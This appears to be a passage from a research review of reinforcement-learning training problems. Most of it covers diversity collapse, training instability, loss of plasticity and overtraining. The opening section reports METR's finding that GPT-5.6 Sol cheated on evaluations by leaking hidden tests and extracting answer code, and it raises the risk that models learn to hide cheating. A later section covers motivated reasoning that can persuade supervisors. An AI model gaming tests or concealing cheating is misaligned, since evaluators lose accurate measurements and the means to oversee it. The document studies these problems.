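Pressure to score well can also distort measurements of a model's ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model succeeds at half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. Transformer's news report on the evaluation, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, explains that METR's software tasks take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

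In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

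The estimate depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several especially informative long tasks, which explains part of the uncertainty. The usual rule could also underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks.

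In some runs, the model cheated to get a high score without solving the task. This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, because METR tested the finished model and did not compare versions with more or less training, or with different rewards. METR also notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

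Training the model not to cheat would reduce the problem only if the developer could detect cheating reliably. Otherwise, the developer is rewarding another proxy, the absence of detected cheating, which a model can satisfy by cheating less or by hiding it better. METR raises this concern about future models and argues that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell which of the two a model was doing.

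## Loss of variety under correct rewards

A policy can lose variety even when every reward is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer or runs the model's code against tests, and every correct solution earns the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that any policy producing only correct outputs gets the maximum reward, whether it spreads its probability over many solutions or puts it all on one. The reward therefore does nothing to preserve variety, and the sampling process tends to reduce it.

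### How the likelier solution pulls ahead

Suppose a model can start a solution in three ways. It picks method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A and B always lead to the right answer, and C never does. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.1 and C has −0.9, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Each method has an adjustable score z, and a higher score means a higher probability. Because the model samples likely methods more often, an average policy gradient step of size η changes each score by

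Δz = η × probability × advantage

That is +0.06η for A, +0.03η for B and −0.09η for C. A and B are equally good, but A gains twice as much. If small steps like this continue until C is down to 1%, A reaches 79% and B falls to 20%. B has lost a third of its probability, though it never produced a wrong answer, and entropy has dropped from 1.30 to 0.80 bits.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the fall in entropy to a covariance. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the same relation step by step. For a small update,

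change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where p is an option's probability. The covariance is positive when the options that are already likely get the larger increases. In the example it is 0.024η, so the first step lowers entropy by about 0.024η nats. If only C were correct, all three changes would have the opposite sign and entropy would rise by the same amount. A correct reward can therefore broaden a policy when it favours something the policy rarely does. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy kept falling.

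An experiment in *UloRL* (2025) supports this account. Entropy fell in three models under ordinary training, but rose when training on correct responses skipped the tokens to which the model already gave a very high probability.

### Performance at zero entropy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a relation between entropy H and test performance R, using runs that did nothing to control entropy:

R = −a e^H + b

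The constants a and b are fitted to each model and dataset. If a = 10 and b = 60, performance is 32.8 when entropy is 1 nat and 43.5 when it is 0.5. At zero entropy, performance is 50 (b − a), the highest value the formula allows. According to Leon Ericsson's blog summary of the paper (2025), the runs covered eleven models. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

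The formula predicts well, but it doesn't prove that losing entropy is what improves performance. Two quantities that move in opposite directions during the same run can fit such a curve without one causing the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions the causal link, citing another team that improved performance by minimising entropy directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run that kept its entropy while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell, and others in which low entropy accompanied productive sharpening.

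### New abilities or concentrated ones?

Whether narrowing matters depends partly on how many attempts a model gets. One model might solve 60% of problems every time and the rest never, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first solves more problems with one attempt at each, but the second is expected to solve more with three independent attempts if only one has to succeed.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
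|---|---|---|
| Solves 60% of problems every time | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every problem 30% of the time | 30% | 99.7% |

The second model is ahead from the third attempt onwards. The first model is twice as good for a user who wants one answer and can't check it, but the second is better for a programmer who can run sixteen attempts through a reliable set of tests.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compares models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that its trained version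 solved.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without giving it new ones. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a school-level benchmark.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

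| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps brought most of the improvement with almost no loss of coverage, the share of problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. The next 300 raised test pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In a comparison of six algorithms, whose GRPO figures match those at 150 steps, three had a test pass@256 slightly above the base model's. These results suggest that much of the narrowing comes from training for too long.

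In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight samples per problem. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64.3% of the training weight went to problems the model already solved in at least seven of its eight attempts.

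Their explanation starts from the slope of pass@k. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a small increase in p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. At p = 1/8 and k = 256, pass@k is already almost 1, so further training on the problem can barely raise it. That training still concentrates the policy, and can make rare solutions to other problems too unlikely to sample. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only with many attempts.

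A model can also become able to solve new problems while the total it can solve falls. Yuan and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is evidence against the base model setting a fixed limit on what training can achieve. However, 256 failures don't prove that a problem was out of reach, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

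*ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, made the opposite claim to Yue and colleagues. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* argues that longer training can let a model solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. With ordinary models, it is hard to tell whether such solutions are new or were already present but rare in the base model.

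### A model with a known history

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided that difficulty by training a small model from scratch on data they had generated themselves, which consisted of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", applying them in turn reduces "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The original training covered only single steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens, and the hard problems were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit.

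The original model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one move, and reused them on later problems.

A second method trained only on the model's successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also copied the invalid moves in those attempts. GRPO could discourage many of those moves because they were also common in failed attempts. The shortcuts emerged reliably only if the original training contained chains of reductions, and a similar number of isolated reductions was not enough.

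The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with Boolean circuits, which combine true and false inputs through logical gates. They first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. That version rarely solved circuits too long for this approach, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. On 7 of 9 suitable circuits, it also applied a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, but it did not apply a structurally different shortcut on any of 11 circuits.

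This shows that a correct reward can lead a model to assemble procedures it almost never produced before. The length limit matters to this result because it ruled out the slower solutions the model had learned. In the circuit experiment, preliminary training had also taught the model to work one gate at a time, which may have made shortcuts rarer. The findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, since training may build new procedures when only those can earn the reward, and mostly concentrate the model's output on existing ones when those already succeed.

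### What the remedies cost

Some remedies change which updates the algorithm allows. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit, which gives rare word-pieces in successful responses more room to grow. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov drops the update for a small share of the word-pieces with high covariance, and their KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to such word-pieces. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running these methods in the verl training library, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

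| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Some individual scores fell despite the better averages. On the 32B model, Clip-Higher lowered the MATH-500 score from 84.2 to 77.2, and Clip-Cov lowered the score on AMC, another competition set, from 69.7 to 67.2. The guide reports better accuracy but not pass@k at large k, so it's unclear whether the models kept their coverage. *What Broke & Why* adds that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

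Simpler measures have done less. According to Ericsson's summary, Cui and colleagues found both an entropy bonus and an ordinary KL penalty ineffective. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature delays the loss of entropy but doesn't stop it. Yue and colleagues also tried raising a model's temperature after training until its entropy matched the base model's, but its pass@k improved only slightly and stayed below the base model's.

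Stopping early has a clearer trade-off. Yuan and colleagues tested it with W-RF, which gives correct samples less weight than incorrect ones. They also tested their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which adds a rule that skips problems where a higher success rate would hardly improve pass@16.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 / pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
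| W-RF, 20 passes | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| W-RF, 5 passes | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| BBG | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

BBG scored 1.4 to 1.8 points lower on pass@1 than 20 passes of W-RF but recovered all the lost coverage. More passes over the same problems reduced coverage, which complicates the case for longer training. These results come from one 7B model and one training set.

A trainer can instead add variety to the training. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, had a separate model suggest four approaches to each problem, and penalised the trained model if some approaches grew much faster than others. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best of five other methods. Its pass@128 was 32.6 points higher than theirs. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement, so the penalty seems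 to matter. The technique requires a capable second model to write the suggestions before training.

### When lost variety makes a model brittle

Losing alternatives does no harm if the remaining method keeps working. Suppose a model must count the shortest routes between opposite corners of a grid two blocks wide and two blocks high. A formula gives 6, and so does listing the routes. A model that always uses the formula is quicker and just as accurate. If roadworks close the central junction, only 2 routes remain, but the formula still gives 6. Listing the routes would give the right answer, so this small change to the problem exposes the brittleness of a model that can only use the formula.

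Huang and colleagues come closest to testing this link. They report that accuracy collapsed in several kinds of RLVR training after the policy had concentrated on one strategy, and that prompting could no longer easily bring out the others. They argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate. Yet a policy that solves each problem by one sound method would earn full marks, so concentration alone can't explain the collapse. They acknowledge that concentration need not cause a collapse on GPQA's multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks and did not change problems to make the favoured method fail.

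A direct test would take models with equal pass@1 but different variety and compare them on problems altered in that way. No such test appears to have been published. Falling entropy or pass@256 therefore shows that a model has fewer ways to succeed on the original problems, but doesn't establish that it will fail on altered ones.

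## Unstable training and loss of the ability to learn

Training can also go wrong because of how it updates the model, regardless of what it rewards. An update can overshoot, or rely on a sample the model would almost never produce. Over longer periods, a network can lose its ability to learn new tasks, or become so sensitive that further training damages what it has already learned.

### Steps too large for the curvature

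Gradient descent repeatedly moves a network's parameters downhill on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The step size η, also called the learning rate, scales each move. In the simplest case there is one parameter x and the loss is ½ax², where a is the curvature and the minimum is at x = 0. The slope at x is ax, so one step changes x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step therefore multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step lands on the opposite side of the minimum and further from it.

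With several parameters, the same rule applies separately along each principal direction of curvature. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1:

| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Factor at curvature 20 | Factor at curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 |

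After 50 steps, the distance in the steep direction has shrunk by a factor of about 70,000 with the first step size and grown by a factor of 9,100 with the second, and growth in a single steep direction is enough to make the whole run diverge.

A quadratic function approximates a network's loss near any point, and the largest curvature at that point is called the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks using every training example in each step. They found that sharpness usually rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed close to that value. They called this the edge of stability. In one run where 2/η was 200, the parameters began to oscillate once sharpness passed 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then continued to fall, though unevenly. When the researchers reduced the step size so that 2/η rose from 200 to 300, sharpness rose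 again until it reached 300.

Keeping the step size below the stability limit makes training slow. In one comparison, training a network took 3,700 steps with a stable step size and 1,000 with a larger one.

### Why the oscillations stop growing

The 2021 experiments left it unclear why training didn't diverge. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) sets out the explanation, from earlier work by Damian and others, that the oscillation itself reduces the curvature.

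In a small example of this, the curvature is a second parameter s instead of a fixed number, so the loss is ½sx². With η = 0.1, the limit on the curvature is 20. The slope with respect to s is ½x², so every step lowers s by 0.05x², whichever side of the minimum x is on.

| Step | x | Curvature s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 21.00 |
| 5 | −1.52 | 20.63 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 19.92 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 18.78 |

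The oscillation grows while s is above 20. By step 10 it has pushed s below 20, and it then shrinks. In a real network, ordinary training tends to raise the sharpness again, so the cycle repeats.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues averaged out the oscillations and derived an equation for the path that remains. The equation closely predicted the long-run course of training in several kinds of network. Their derivation is informal and covers only training on all the examples at once. It also takes the rise in sharpness as given, because nobody has explained it theoretically. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η for one simple function.

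Language models train on small random batches, usually with an optimiser such as Adam, which averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Adam's stability limit applies to the rescaled curvature and is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times the limit for plain gradient descent, where β sets how slowly old gradients fade. With β = 0.9, it is 19 times as high.

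Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the effect while pretraining language models with up to 787 million parameters. At various points in training, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further steps. The approximation always diverged at first, even though the real training was stable, because each step multiplies displacement along a direction of negative curvature by a factor above 1, whatever the step size. After they corrected for those directions, a typical simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size but diverged at 1.2 times. Most of the points they tested were near the edge in this way. The effect disappeared when the learning rate was small enough or the batches were too small.

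Sharpness doesn't always rise either. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. At low rates, sharpness ended below its starting value.

The instability at the edge of stability is therefore real but limited. Small disturbances grow and change the path training takes, but they also reduce the curvature that made them grow.

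### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning can fail more abruptly in language models. Large training systems usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute the parameter updates with another. The two programs do their arithmetic slightly differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical parameters. *Beyond Precision* (2026) cites a growing number of papers that treat this mismatch as a main cause of unstable training.

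Let μ(y) be the probability of a response y in the sampling program, π(y) its probability in the training program, and g(y) the update it would produce. The trainer wants the average update under π, but the samples come from μ. Weighting each sample by the ratio π/μ corrects the average:

Σ μ(y) × [π(y)/μ(y)] × g(y) = Σ π(y) × g(y)

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes some word-pieces that had a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program but as low as 0.01 in the training program. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025. If the advantage is +1, the plain policy gradient pushes up the word-piece's score by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Multiplying by the ratio reduces this to about 0.025, so leaving the ratio out makes the push 40 times too large.

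Clipping doesn't necessarily help. If the training program computes both the old and the new probability, their ratio starts at 1 regardless of the mismatch. Including μ in the ratio corrects the average, but the ratios multiply along a response. If each of 500 word-pieces is 1% more probable in the training program, the response gets a weight of about 145, and a few such responses can dominate an update.

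Stale samples cause the same problem even when the software is identical. To save time, trainers may reuse responses for several updates or generate new ones with a slightly older version of the model. If a word-piece had a probability of 0.4 when the model wrote it and has 0.1 now, the ratio is 0.25.

The LongCat-Next paper reports that a severe mismatch between the two probabilities of a few tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse. Elsewhere in the same response, the two probabilities differed by only about 0.001 on average, so the average mismatch would have looked harmless. When more responses contained a gap above 0.4, gradients and entropy also surged, whereas correct rewards tend to reduce entropy gradually. Some remedies delayed the surge by only a few steps. Strict filtering worked better because it kept the mismatched samples out of training. This result is stronger evidence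 than the correlation that mismatch was the cause, but the evidence comes from one model.

*Beyond Precision* reports that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, contradicting the view that it is a fixed numerical error. Its remedy, halving the learning rate at regular intervals down to a set minimum, kept the mismatch at a safe level. If rounding alone determined the size of the mismatch, smaller updates should make little difference. The result therefore suggests that large updates move the model to parameters where the two programs' outputs differ more.

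Other proposals try to remove the disagreement at its source. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) cites work on the 16-bit number format FP16 and on aligning the routers of mixture-of-experts models. These routers choose which parts of the network process each word-piece, and a small numerical difference can change the choice. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites methods that mask some of the data instead.

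A mismatch in a single token can ruin a training run. It can cause a collapse even when every reward is correct, whereas majority-vote training can collapse because its reward favours that outcome.

### Networks that stop learning new tasks

A network can also complete a long period of training and then learn new tasks poorly. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and pairing the 1,000 kinds gave about half a million possible tasks. The researchers trained the network on each task with 250 passes through 1,200 pictures, then tested it on 200 others. Between tasks, they reset the final layer's weights and kept all the other parameters.

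The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no intermediate features to learn, and some did worse. The researchers averaged the results over 30 runs, and the decline appeared with many network designs and step sizes.

Losing the ability to learn differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it learned earlier. Dohare and colleagues separated the two in another experiment by adding classes of pictures five at a time while continuing to train the network on the old ones. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it started to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

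A simulated four-legged robot showed the same problem in reinforcement learning. The robot had to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and it adapted less well after each change. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The data it learned from still changed in this case because the robot's behaviour changed.

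The researchers found three changes inside the networks. Many units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. The remaining units had become more alike, so the networks represented their inputs in fewer distinct ways. The weights had also grown. Dormancy is hard to reverse in a common type of unit that outputs zero for any negative input. At zero output, the unit passes back no gradient, so training can't adjust the weights that would reactivate it. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proposes a related cause, too much nonlinearity, and presents evidence that deep networks made only of linear layers do not lose plasticity.

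Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a few steps to ordinary training:

1. Keep a running average of how much each unit contributes to the next layer, calculated as the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Occasionally select the unit that contributes least, ignoring units that are too new to judge.
3. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already does.

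The method rarely replaces units. In the experiment with 100 classes, it replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates. The method prevented the loss of plasticity in both picture experiments, and the walking robot kept improving when the method also included a small penalty on large weights. The penalty alone helped in many cases, but Adam and some other popular techniques made the loss of plasticity worse.

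Loss of plasticity is a form of rigidity in which new training no longer changes the network as it should. It is uncertain whether this happens in large language models. The networks in these experiments were small, and Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic test on language models would be too expensive. In a simpler test with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

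### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Longer pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different stages of pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was worse by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on a set of science questions. Springer and colleagues called this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

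The saved versions also differed in learning rate, which OLMo's developers had lowered during pretraining. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the trained models' parameters. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Past some point, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

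They derived the same trade-off for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. If σ is the strength of the next pattern, d the network's width and γ the size of the noise, learning that pattern changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 1 may lower the loss by up to 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06, because the noise in the newly learned pattern adds more to the loss than the pattern removes.

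Fine-tuning had a similar effect to noise, and lower learning rates reduced the damage. But a low rate can prevent the model from learning the new task. Even when the researchers chose the best rate for each of six tasks, more pretraining eventually worsened the model's predictions of general text after fine-tuning on four of them. On two tasks, it also worsened performance on the task itself.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, 2026) also found more forgetting in later versions of several models, but they attribute this to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone. Lowering the rate raises the limit 2/η, which lets sharpness increase, and a sharper model changes more under the same fine-tuning step. The researchers estimated sharpness by adding noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed.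 In SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining, estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell. It then rose quickly, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues say that they can't claim causality, and most of their models had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a learning rate of zero, but those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. This is evidence that the final learning rate isn't the whole explanation. The decay could still be a cause, because a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low rates.

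*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides more direct evidence for the role of sharpness. In 60-million-parameter models, overtraining set in later with an optimiser designed to avoid sharp regions than with the standard one. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay also gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, even when they made the original model worse.

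An overtrained model's fault is closer to brittleness than to rigidity or instability, because a modest change to its parameters causes a large loss of ability. Fine-tuning changes the model too much for it to be rigid, and its pretraining can be stable.

### Drift under repeated modification

Developers may modify a model many times, and each round could slightly change traits they didn't mean to change. According to one argument, a model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend, could gradually drift this way. No experiment described here tests this over many rounds, but a toy model makes the argument's assumptions clear.

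Suppose each modification shifts a trait by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, independently of earlier shifts. After n modifications, the standard deviation of the total shift is √n, so it reaches 10 after 100. If every shift went the same way, the total would grow in proportion to n instead. If the shifts are random but developers remove a tenth of the accumulated shift before each new modification, the standard deviation levels off at 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3.

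The argument therefore depends on whether developers can detect and correct the drift. If they test only a proxy for the trait, they may keep the proxy steady while the trait keeps drifting. Gupta and colleagues' models followed cues more after one round of harmless further training, but a single round can't show whether such changes would accumulate, level off or cancel out.

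## Reasoning that defends a conclusion already fixed

Developers often read a model's chain of thought to find out why it gave an answer. The text can mislead them if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misreports what drove the answer. It can also mislead them if it accurately records motivated reasoning, which is biased towards one conclusion from the start. For example, a model might recommend an investment because a note in its prompt praised it. If the model then writes that it relied on the company's accounts, its explanation is unfaithful. If it does weigh the accounts, but counts every good figure and explains away every bad one, its reasoning is motivated, and even an accurate record of it is a poor guide for the investor.

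*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) treats these properties as independent, so a model can have either without the other. They are hard to tell apart in an experiment because most tests examine either the quality of the written arguments or what changes the answer, but not both.

### Trained one way, instructed the other

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to prefer one kind of answer. They then gave it a list of principles, which they call a constitution, that demanded the opposite. They did this in five settings:

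| Setting | What training rewarded | What the principles demanded |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Risky | Recommending the safe option | Recommending the risky option |
| Safe | Recommending the risky option | Recommending the safe option |
| Now | Recommending a larger, later reward | Recommending a smaller, immediate one |
| Later | Recommending a smaller, immediate reward | Recommending a larger, later one |

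In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, reasoning before it answered. The researchers kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt as a good example and the lowest-scoring one as a bad example, then updated the model with KTO, a method that learns from examples labelled this way. They rewarded the preferred answer and the correct format, but no particular style of reasoning.

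Tests on about 60 new prompts per setting showed that, as training went on, the models followed the principles less often in all five settings and their reasoning became more motivated. One model argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry, raising awareness and so leading to change. Another, whose principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, chose the immediate reward and argued that it might not need the later one in a year.

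Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check its ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 random responses from the eighth round of the Later setting. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. With ratings grouped into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.802, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini was therefore good at detecting what the researcher regarded as motivated reasoning, but less precise about its degree. The check covered only one round of one setting, and the human rater was not independent of the study.

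The judge's scores also closely tracked how often the models broke the principles. A model that discusses a principle and then breaks it usually has to misread the principle or play it down, unless it admits it is disobeying. The scores may therefore add little to the simpler finding that training overrode the instructions.

Another problem is that, in every setting except HarmBench, the main prompt asked the model to say what it thought the correct response was before working through the principles. A language model writes from left to right, so it has already given an answer when it discusses the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes the whole response in one go and has read the principles before it starts. That is true, but if its first answer breaks the principles, the model must still either retract it or defend it.

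Prompt order cannot explain the whole result. Motivated reasoning increased from round to round while the prompt stayed the same, and it also increased on HarmBench, where the model did not have to answer first. Howe and Carroll also tried a version of the prompt that told the model to follow the principles directly. The models complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still fell during training and motivated reasoning still rose, though less smoothly. Prompt order therefore probably made the effect larger and cleaner, but it's hard to say by how much because the researchers ran each experiment only once.

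Someone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning can be persuaded by that reasoning to approve an answer that would have looked wrong by itself.

### Signs before the reasoning starts

If a model settles on an answer early and then argues for it, its internal activations might show this before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested this on three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B). They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint towards each option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer presented as the model's own, or a tag in the prompt that marked an option as correct.

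They labelled each hinted response by comparing it with the unhinted one. Suppose the model answers A without a hint. If a hint towards B makes it answer B, the response is "motivated". If it still answers A, the response is "resistant". If the hint points to A and the model answers A, the response is "aligned".

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict these labels. Probes on the activations just before the first word of reasoning distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 65% to 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random motivated response higher than a random response of another kind, so guessing gives 50%. When the task was only to separate motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full chain of thought. Probes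 on the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly on Llama.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. In one layer of Qwen, on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell in the middle to close to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it prepares to answer. The probes for Qwen and Gemma could recover the hint at the end even when the model gave a different answer, so they were not simply detecting the answer it was about to write.

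None of this proves that the model chose its answer before it began to reason. An early probe might instead detect that the model is unsure about the question, and an unsure model would be more likely to follow any hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behaviour.

Their label also covers more than its name suggests. An expert's opinion is some evidence, so switching to it may be reasonable, in which case the fault is not mentioning it. For the expert and tag hints, the researchers excluded chains of thought that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't apply this filter to the planted earlier answers, which caused the most switches, so some of those chains of thought may have openly mentioned the earlier answer. They also tested only finished models, so their results don't show what in training produced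 the behaviour.

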